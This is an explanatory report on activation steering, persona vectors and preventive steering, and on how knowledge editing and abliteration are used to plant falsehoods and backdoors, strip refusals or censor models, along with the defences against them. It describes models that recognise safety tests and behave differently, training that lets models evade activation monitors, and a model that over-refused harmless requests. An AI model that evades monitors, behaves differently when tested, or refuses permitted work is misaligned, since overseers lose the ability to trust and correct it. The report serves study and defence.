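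The result for sparse autoencoders looks especially bad because the concepts came from the labels of their own features, but many of those labels were shallow or inaccurate. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then scored about as well as low-rank adapters had on AxBench. They still scored below prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

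Prompting also gained much more from the larger model. Its scores rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while those for the mean difference stayed below 0.33. Mark Kurzeja and a co-author saw a similar result with Google's Gemini 1.5. Their trained steering vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%, but they ended the project after an updated version of the model followed prompts so much better that the vectors no longer had an advantage.

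### Imitating a prompt

Like steering, a prompt works by changing activations, so researchers can measure its effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

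They therefore trained a vector together with a small function that sets its strength at each token:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) × *v*

If *w* · *h* + *b* is −2 at one token and 3 at the next, the first token's activations don't change and the second's move by 3*αv*. On AxBench's larger model, the version that does this at every layer scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, it scored 0.871, and prompting scored 0.731.

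Heyman and Vandeputte also steered models towards personality traits such as sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They adjusted the steering strength so that the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The simple mean difference then averaged between 29 and 35 out of 100 across the traits on three models, while prompting averaged between 72 and 96. The new method beat prompting on all three, by about one point on the two Llama models and 12 points on a Qwen model.

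These gains come from training on replies that a prompt produced, so the method needs a prompt that works or another source of good examples. A single vector also cannot represent details such as how many sections a reply should have. In a test of formatting instructions, the best steering method beat prompting on two of four models and lost on the other two. Combining steering with prompting beat prompting alone on all four, but usually made the replies somewhat less coherent.

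### Counting the side effects

AxBench measures only whether a steered reply is relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, and compares 23 methods on the same two models. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. This result depends partly on how the researchers weighted the eleven measures in their average.

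The table gives some of the results for the smaller model, with each method set to the strength that gave it its best overall score. The first three columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
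|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Low-rank adapters | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method expressed concepts most strongly, so it may suit someone who cares more about strength than relevance. For most other purposes, prompting worked better in these tests. The tested models are small and date from 2024. Newer models generally follow instructions better, which probably favours prompting further.

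### Is the control finer?

Supporters of steering are right that it can change one trait at a time, with adjustable strength and no new data, but each of these advantages is smaller than it sounds.

A steering vector rarely changes only one trait, because concepts share units and their directions overlap. Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias, among the evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others. Prompts can also have unintended effects, but the operator can write exceptions into a prompt, such as telling the model to stay formal except when quoting someone.

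Steering differs most clearly from prompting in its adjustable strength. An operator can set *α* to 0.4 or 0.5, while a prompt such as "be slightly more formal" has no exact meaning. In the tests by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, some weak interventions improved abilities they did not target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. But side effects increase with strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 towards 50 behaviours. As *α* increased, the target trait usually first strengthened and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

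Bas and Novak also found that steering's performance varied widely between kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A vector can apparently strengthen a general tendency more easily than it can supply the many facts of a biography. Even the personality result needs caution, because average coherence across all their trials was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. This gap in coherence may explain why Heyman and Vandeputte, who held coherence equal, found simple steering so much weaker.

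The claim about data is only partly true. A prompt needs no examples, and steering with an existing autoencoder feature needs no new ones, though training the autoencoder required a great many activations. A mean difference does need examples of the trait, but just a few produce a relatively large share of its full effect. Bas and Novak found that larger sets allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

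Steering can also work on one input and fail on another. Earlier work that Bas and Novak describe found that, for some concepts, a vector produced the opposite of the intended effect. Bas and Novak tested whether the size of the difference between the two sets' activations could predict success, but found no correlation (−0.045). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that how well the sets separate along the line between their averages does predict success. The two results are compatible because sets with the same difference in averages can overlap by different amounts. In the formality example, the average readings differ by 17 and the sets do not overlap. If readings within each set varied by 50, the averages would still differ by 17, but many formal texts would have lower readings than informal ones.

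### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the mean difference to character traits. Given a description of a trait, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact), a program generates instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, collects the model's replies, and takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using the resulting vector to monitor a trait, suppress it while the model runs, and prevent it from developing during training.

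Monitoring only requires reading the activations along the vector, as in the last column of the formality table. AxBench's detection results suggest that simple averages can do this well, although those tests involved concepts in text, not changes in a model's character.

The preventive use is less intuitive. The developer adds the vector for a bad trait while fine-tuning the model on data that might teach it that trait, then removes the vector when training ends. Suppose the training texts require a reading of 22 and the model's reading is 5. Ordinary training would change the weights to add the missing 17. If the vector already supplies 17, training needs to change the weights less, and the reading should return to about 5 once the vector is removed.

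Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this by teaching a Qwen model with 7 billion weights 1,000 facts that postdate its training data. Learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate, or make up answers, more often. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but increased hallucination. Subtracting the vector at run time returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Preventive steering also returned hallucination to that level, but kept accuracy at 79%, with almost no loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

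Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a harder task in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that demonstrated sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the rates of these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the rates after the same training with the strongest preventive steering. The last column shows how many harmful requests from a standard test succeeded after training on the hallucination data, without and with steering. All figures are percentages.

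| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering against hallucination changed the model's refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This unintended side effect was welcome, and it may partly undo damage from the training data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. With the sycophancy vector, safety scores moved in different directions. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and did not change on another. Each figure comes from a single run. The suppression may be weaker than in Chen and Arditi's experiment because Tang and colleagues steered one layer instead of all of them and used data that consisted of examples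 of the trait.

A simpler alternative is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model to show the bad trait during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with preventive steering in nine experiments, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. On average, neither was clearly better. But inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in three experiments where a prompt could not reliably produce the bad trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech. Preventive steering worked in two of these three. The paper's own method, which adds a small trained adapter instead of a vector, worked in all three, but its average advantage across the nine experiments was uncertain.

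### Steering in safety tests

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts, a co-author of AxBench, wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gave the example of extreme sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing training and the system prompt.

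The next month, Anthropic used steering for a problem that prompts handle badly. Models sometimes recognise a safety test and say so, and they might behave worse with real users. Telling a model that the situation is real does not help much, because a test could contain the same sentence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on this problem, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered the model with autoencoder features related to evaluation and with vectors from pairs such as "fiction" and "real" scenarios. The model then mentioned less often that it was in a test.

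A model that stops mentioning a test may still recognise it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to behave differently in tests in a known way. It added type hints, which are optional labels, to its Python code more often in tests than in normal use. With steering, the model behaved in tests as it did in normal use.

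In 2026, Anthropic used autoencoder features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also steered Claude Mythos Preview to make it less aware of being tested or monitored. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report, the steered model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. The model may have been more careful before steering because it recognised the tests, or the steering vectors may also have weakened refusals, as can happen with persona vectors. Comparing these vectors with others of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

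A vector's name is also a poor guide to its effects. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the same report, describes how steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common.

### Training on the signal

If a persona vector can detect a bad trait, a developer might want to train the model to keep the vector's reading low. That training may remove the trait, or it may lead the model to represent the trait along another direction that the vector doesn't measure. The reading is low either way, so the developer can't tell from it which happened, and in the second case the vector no longer works as a monitor.

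*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) studied this problem by training models to evade monitors of their activations. When a probe's score fell, it was mainly because of changes in the early layers and in layers near the one the probe used, which suggests that part of the change was specific to that probe. The researchers also retrained the probe with some of the altered model's outputs. The probe stopped improving once these outputs made up 5% of its training data, so a developer who has examples of the new behaviour may not need many. But those examples are difficult to get, because the monitor was meant to find them.

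Preventive steering avoids the most direct form of this problem. The training objective does not reward a low reading, and the added vector supplies the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to develop it elsewhere. A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, instead removes the trait's direction during training. The data still favors the trait, which could push the model to learn it along other directions. Riché and colleagues found that ablation was on average less effective than preventive steering at suppressing the bad trait while keeping the good one, but their comparison does not show that learning along other directions was the cause.

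Training can hide a trait even when it doesn't reward a low reading of that trait. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, a bad trait could return when a prompt shared keywords with the instruction used in training, or even negated that instruction. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would have missed the trait.

The usual precaution is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only for testing. An experiment by Hua and colleagues gives this some support. They built their steering vector from the original model, before training it to behave differently in tests, and the vector still worked afterwards. But the training did not penalise the model's activity along that vector, so the result does not show that a monitor would still work after training aimed at evading it.

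## How editing methods can be misused, and what defends against it

Knowledge editing is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as intended ones, because the same calculation can correct a fact or falsify it. For example, Friedrich Merz succeeded Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany in May 2025. Someone can update an old model by changing its answer from Scholz to Merz, or plant a false answer in a newer model by changing Merz to Scholz. ROME, which rewrites a fact in one weight matrix, uses a key for the subject and a value that produces the new name, and its formula is the same whether or not that name is correct.

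CounterFact, the usual test of editing methods, contains only false statements, so researchers judge a method by how well it plants falsehoods. Someone trying to deceive a model's users would probably choose the method with the highest score.

### Three different harms

The most obvious misuse is deceiving a model's users. A third party alters the model and distributes it to people who believe they are downloading the original or an honest improvement.

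When someone strips a model's safeguards, the user usually knows about the change and wants it. The people at risk are outsiders, such as the targets of a scam that the model helps to write.

In quiet censorship, a model's owner makes the model omit or misstate something before release. This also deceives users, but the altered model is the official one, and they have no unaltered version to compare it with.

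A defence against one of these harms can be useless against another. Proof that a file comes unchanged from its developer would protect users from tampering by a third party, but it would not stop a developer who censors or a user who wants to remove the safeguards.

### The case that editing is a safety risk

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers have largely overlooked the dangers of knowledge editing. Their argument has four premises: the methods suit attackers, researchers have already demonstrated misuse, model-sharing sites do not verify changes, and few people are aware of the problem. The main objection is that ordinary fine-tuning can do the same harm.

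Some researchers argue that editing methods suit attackers because they are accessible, cheap to run, effective and hard to notice. Most of the code is public, and free software libraries let people with little programming skill apply several methods to many models. But fine-tuning software is also free and easy to use, so accessibility alone does not distinguish editing from fine-tuning.

Cost is a better argument. The position paper compares what different methods need in order to change a single fact:

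| Method | Examples needed | Original weights changed | Weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Thousands | 100% | None |
| Low-rank adapters | Hundreds | None | About 1% |
| MEND | 1 | Up to 4% | None |
| MEMIT | 1 | Up to 3.4% | None |
| ROME | 1 | Up to 1% | None |

After training a second network, MEND can edit ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights in under seven seconds, while MEMIT takes almost three minutes. The gap between editing and fine-tuning is smaller in practice than in the table. A language model can write the training examples cheaply, as in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues. Developers can also merge a low-rank adapter into the original matrices, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. Editing therefore mostly helps an attacker who can put very little money or effort into the attack.

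Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's scores in GPT-2 XL as evidence that editing is effective. On a set of factual questions, ROME scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalisation. Such scores overstate how well edits work when the model writes a normal reply. That may not matter to an attacker if the model gives the false answer often enough when asked the most common form of the question.

The damage that edits cause weakens the claim that they are hard to notice because they are highly specific. Some single ROME edits made a model's text collapse, and long sequences of edits with ROME or MEMIT made models unusable. Youssef and colleagues reply that a corrected version of ROME avoids the single-edit collapses, and that other families of methods seem free of most of these side effects. This reply is convincing for one false fact but weaker for a false story with many parts, where edits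 interfere with one another and the model contradicts itself. An attacker who wanted to plant such a story would do better to fine-tune the model on documents. The danger specific to editing is therefore fairly narrow, namely that someone with few resources could quickly plant one precise falsehood.

### Misuse in the laboratory

Two studies used editing to insert backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model favour the attacker whenever certain words appear in its input. A bank that used such a model to assess loans might approve every application containing the attacker's phrase. In one study, the backdoor took about two minutes to insert and survived later fine-tuning.

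Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted misinformation and bias in language models by editing them. False claims about everyday knowledge, such as that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, took hold more easily than those about specialised subjects. Inserting a single sentence biased against one gender made Llama 3 more biased in most of the other categories tested, which included race, religion and disability.

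This spread makes the harm worse, but it may also make the edit easier to find. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing poses a new kind of risk because the usual checks look for systematic patterns, which an edited model may not show. That is plausible for an isolated false fact, but a biased sentence that shifts the model's answers on several other subjects does produce a pattern, which an ordinary test for bias might detect.

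Another study trained edited models to be more persuasive, then placed them in conversation with unedited ones. The false claims spread to the unedited models, more successfully as the conversation went on. They lasted longer when the unedited models could consult records of earlier chats. Two of the five studies also found that editing can break a model's safety training. Inserting one unethical answer made the model give more unethical answers on other topics.

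All of these results come from experiments, and fine-tuning could probably have produced most of them. The studies show that the misuse is possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone attempts it.

### Sharing models without checks

The third premise is that sites such as Hugging Face, where people download models and upload modified versions, do not check whether a modified model is the product of the training its publisher describes. Youssef and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise news articles, adds a few political falsehoods, and publishes it as a better summariser. The model does summarise better, so users have no reason to suspect it.

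A site that cannot verify a model's history cannot rule out harmful edits or harmful fine-tuning. The problem is therefore wider than editing, and the objection about fine-tuning does not weaken the premise.

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated the problem publicly with PoisonGPT, a copy of GPT-J that it had edited with ROME to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the Moon. The edited model answered other questions normally. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI, the research group that had made GPT-J. The edited and original models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on a standard test involving toxic language, so a user relying on that test would not have noticed the edit.

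Mithril was promoting a product for proving where a model came from, so it had an interest in the result. It also chose a falsehood that almost any reader would recognise. The demonstration still showed that the site would host an altered model under a misleading name, and that a benchmark score is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

It is less clear how many people such a model could reach. Most people use closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. But Youssef and colleagues argue that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that one journalist's articles may reach millions of readers who never use the model. They rate these indirect users as the most vulnerable, because readers may not know that a model was involved. They also point out that an employee with access to the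 weights could edit a closed model.

The last premise, low awareness, holds up better for users than for institutions. Users tend to blame wrong answers on the ordinary unreliability of AI, so a user who catches the model in a contradiction will probably not suspect tampering. The damage done by clumsy edits is therefore less of a protection than it seems. In early 2025, the European Union's AI Act was one of the few laws that addressed deliberate alteration of a model. Politicians have since begun to pay attention to altered models, mainly because of models that no longer refuse requests.

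### Models that no longer refuse

In 2024, researchers found that chat models represent refusal in a surprisingly simple way. Others used this finding to build public tools that remove refusal, a process usually called abliteration.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published in May, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In June, Digital Today's *GitHub tool bypasses AI safeguards* reported a claim by the maker of one tool that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total. The download total doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, and it comes from someone with an interest in a high number.

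Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Anthropic measured the effect of abliteration on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The original model scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and its other abilities did not fall significantly. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits when open-weight models look dangerous, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

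An edit that removes refusals is much more specific than most edits in the research literature. It leaves the model's knowledge alone, and the editor does not have to make new facts consistent with old ones. The damage caused by editing therefore gives outsiders little protection in this case.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, and did so before 2024, but removing them has since become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and that a person with a $400 laptop could now do it.

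Nobody knows how much harm uncensored models have caused, because they run on people's own computers, where developers cannot see what users ask. WYSU reports only anecdotal evidence, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building, and a user of a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement, since some respond enthusiastically to violent plans. Hunter also sees legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible attacks.

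The maker of the tool defends it on political grounds. He argues that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable to ask, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This argument about who should set the limits has some force when the limits block harmless questions, but it doesn't address the worry about people who want help with violence.

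### A company that sells them

By September 2026 a Palo Alto company called Abliteration was selling access to such models and advertising AI that "doesn't say no". Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) describes the company's main product, a version of GLM-5.3 launched on August 31. Customers can use it through a website or connect their own software to it, so they don't need the hardware to run a large model or the skill to alter one.

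A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot generate images or video. These limits do not seem to extend to hacking or biology. According to Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, the service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen when TechCrunch tested it in September. The agreement does not show that the help would have worked.

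Abliteration presents itself as a service for defenders. Security teams often test their own systems by attacking them, and mainstream models sometimes refuse to help. One of Abliteration's founders argued that defenders have to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The complaint about refusals is real. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. But a service meant only for defenders could check its customers' identities. Abliteration instead promised, when it announced a cheaper model in October, not to retain what users type or receive. This protects a security team's secrets but also makes misuse hard to investigate.

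Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the business a "nightmare scenario" that would lead to a grey market in altered copies of well-known models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to American companies selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

McGuire's complaint reflects a gap in US policy. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models to the government for a safety check before release. The framework exempts open-source models, and no federal rule requires developers to include specific safeguards. On September 29 technology executives signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, which the president reportedly called "morally binding". A check before release would not have covered Abliteration's product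 anyway, because it is an altered copy of a model that a Chinese company had already published.

The administration had also considered banning the domestic use of Chinese open-weight models, according to reports in July. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded with an open letter arguing that open weights give small firms and universities access to advanced AI and let many more people look for flaws. Meta and Microsoft endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not, and each side's position fits its business interests.

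The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes a narrower rule that would place obligations on inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. It could cover a business like Abliteration without banning open weights, but it would not affect people who run the models at home.

### Censorship by the owner

A model's owner could use the same methods to make it forget something embarrassing or politically inconvenient. Gandikota and colleagues used a formula to make a model produce the same output for an artist's name as for "art", and the formula could just as easily make it produce the same output for the name of a protest as for "crowd". Methods that train a language model to write about virology like a novice would presumably also work for a massacre or a corporate scandal.

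None of the five studies that Youssef and colleagues collected tests this use, so the concern rests on what the methods can do. A company that runs its model as a service also has simpler options, such as filtering the replies or adding instructions to the prompt. Editing the weights would be more useful for an open-weight model, because the owner loses control of filters and prompts once people download it.

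Such censorship would be hard to detect. A refusal at least shows that a subject is off limits, while an edited model might give a fluent wrong answer or respond as if it had no information about the event. The weaknesses of erasure would help the user, because a little further training might restore the suppressed knowledge. A model trained from the start on censored text would be harder to expose, since it would have no hidden knowledge to recover.

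### Finding an edit

The earliest detectors checked one fact at a time. Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's activations and output probabilities. It worked especially well on edits made with ROME and similar methods. It worked less well on methods in which a second network predicts the weight changes, particularly when the facts differed from those in the classifier's training data. Other researchers trained classifiers to distinguish harmless updates from edits that insert misinformation, bias or offensive content. This is possible because the inserted content differs, even though the editing formula is the same.

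These detectors are limited in practice because someone has to supply the facts to check, and a user who already suspected the claim about Gagarin would not need a classifier.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to read the inserted answer from the weights alone. They gave the model a fixed, meaningless input of five new tokens, put an edited matrix in its usual place, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model output the answer that the edit had inserted. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model could also output the inserted answer for matrices outside this training set. For example, if an edit had changed the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model would output "Paris". This greatly narrows the search for the false statement, though it does not reveal the whole statement.

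### Reversing an edit

The same study also found a way to undo edits without knowing what they were. Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one pieces, and a standard procedure called singular value decomposition sorts these pieces by size. ROME has to make the new answer very strong, so its change tends to be among the largest pieces. Deleting the largest pieces should then remove the edit. In this small example, the edit added 9 to the top left number:

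```
original     edited       largest piece deleted
[1  0]       [10  0]      [0  0]
[0  1]       [ 0  1]      [0  1]
```

The deletion removes both the edit and the 1 that was there before it. In a real matrix with over a thousand pieces, deleting a few does much less damage, though it may still remove some of the original information.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost identical in direction to ROME's change, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. The researchers therefore tried deleting between 1 and 15 of them. The table gives the results for ROME edits in per cent, with the reversal figures taken at the best setting for each model:

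| Model | Inserted answer identified | Identified for new kinds of fact | Original answer restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Both methods did best on the oldest model and worst on Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the false answers remained. In every model, removing the false answer was easier than restoring the true one. The reversal figures also cover only the next token, so they do not show whether a full reply would match the original model's.

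The identification method is also limited by its training examples, which came from editing the same models. A defender who can make such examples probably has the original weights, and could more simply compare them directly with the suspect model's weights. Reversal needs neither training examples nor the original weights, so it is more useful when the original is missing.

These results also weaken the claim that edits are hard to notice. A user reading the model's replies may not notice a ROME edit, but a specialist can find the concentrated change it makes to one matrix. An attacker who knew this could switch to fine-tuning, which usually spreads its changes over many matrices. The dishonest news summariser is the hardest case for a defender, because comparing it with the original model would show many differences, nearly all of them harmless.

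### Signing model files

A simpler defence against impostors is to sign the file. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails for any altered copy, however it was edited. This makes signing far more reliable than any detector based on activations or weights.

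However, a signature shows only who published a file. A user who looked for EleutherAI's signature would have detected PoisonGPT, but one who trusted the misspelt name would not have. The dishonest summariser would pass the check if its publisher signed it, and so would a censored model signed by its owner.

To guard against a case like the summariser, someone would have to verify that the weights result from the training the publisher describes. Youssef and colleagues call for such checks. The obvious method is to repeat the training, but this is expensive, and small numerical differences between machines can prevent an exact match. The same researchers also suggest badges for publishers who declare their edits. These would help honest publishers stand out, but a dishonest one could declare some edits and omit others.

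### Models built to resist tampering

None of this stops users who alter a model for themselves. Only a model that is hard to alter could stop them, and current open-weight models are not. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) developed a standard set of tampering attacks and tried them on 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The attacks could defeat the safeguards of all 21, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026).

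Some defences make it harder to remove a model's refusals. In September 2026, Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University introduced one that edits a finished model's weights before release. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports that it cut the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it under 10% in six model families. The success rate of an automated tool that alters the weights fell from 88.7% to 18%. The defence also took far fewer resources to apply than those that require training.

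The second result is probably the better guide to what would happen after release. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying changes in private, without a time limit, and needs to succeed only once before sharing the result with others. The developer cannot withdraw or repair copies that people have already downloaded. For this reason, the Combating Terrorism Center wants developers to test models' resistance to abliteration before release.

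Youssef and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, in which any edit made without a private key would ruin the model's general abilities. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to build. Ordinary software can block unauthorized commands, but a model's weights are only numbers in a file, and anyone with the file can overwrite them. The damage would therefore have to result from how the network computes, for every edit an attacker might try.

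Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has so far held up better than any safeguard added to a trained model, and removing a filtered model's refusals would not give it knowledge it never had. But filtering cannot stop someone from planting a false fact in the model, or from using it for tasks that need only ordinary skills, such as writing scam messages.

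## Should safety researchers publish their editing methods?

Much of the misuse that worries critics of model editing depends on openly published methods. Meng and colleagues released ROME's code in 2022, along with interactive notebooks and their test data. The next year, Mithril Security used ROME to make PoisonGPT. Some safety researchers think the field should keep part of its work private.

The argument for withholding a method has three premises:

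- Publishing the method adds marginal risk, which is harm beyond what people could already do without it.
- Withholding it would delay misuse.
- The delay is worth more than the scrutiny, replication and defensive work that secrecy prevents.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and a premise can be true of one method and false of another.

### How much risk a publication adds

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether potential attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Who benefits depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps strong researchers who had not thought of it, code helps people who could not write the program, and trained weights help people who cannot afford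 to train the model.

Publishing fact-editing methods adds fairly little risk, because fine-tuning can do most of the same harm. Publication most helps people who can run a script but would not prepare a set of training texts.

Findings about refusal seem to have had a larger effect, judging by the growth since 2024 in abliterated models, which are edited to stop refusing requests. Some of that growth may reflect the rising popularity of open-weight models in general. Many of the people who made these models also relied on tools that others had built from the original finding. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned in 2020 that a paper published without code often prompts further work that makes its method easier to use.

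Researchers sometimes defend publishing by saying that another team would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can excuse itself by pointing to the others. That is a good way to choose a rule for the field, but one team can't delay a method's release much by withholding its own work if three others are about to publish.

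### Whom withholding delays

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same.

Withholding may therefore delay some people much more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a rate *λ* at which it finds an adequate substitute for something withheld. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

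exp(−*λt*)

and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Releasing the item immediately helps only those who would not have had a substitute by then, so the same expression measures how much a group gains from release. With Commey's baseline rates, the results after one year are:

| Group | Rate *λ* | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Would gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
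| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

On these assumptions, withholding editing methods hinders defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who are better at stealing, copying or rebuilding what they need. But it hinders opportunistic attackers most. A state that wants to spread propaganda through an altered model will hardly be delayed, while a person with no technical skill who wants help with a scam might give up. The right decision therefore depends on which attackers cause most of the harm.

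The rates are assumptions, and Commey found that each of the model's four release policies was best under some of those assumptions. The model also concerns the release of whole AI systems. An editing method is probably easier to rediscover because its central formula may fit on one line, so the delay would be shorter for every group with some technical skill.

### What secrecy costs

Editing and erasure methods depend heavily on outside tests to reveal their flaws. Later studies recovered concepts that Gandikota and colleagues had erased, restored hazardous knowledge that RMU had removed, and found that AlphaEdit breaks down after more edits. In each case the original results looked good, and the people who found the problem needed to know how the method worked. If RMU had stayed private, a developer might have relied on it and released a model whose hazardous knowledge anyone could recover.

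Defences also depend on access to editing methods. Youssef and colleagues needed these methods to make the hundreds of edited matrices they trained their detector on.

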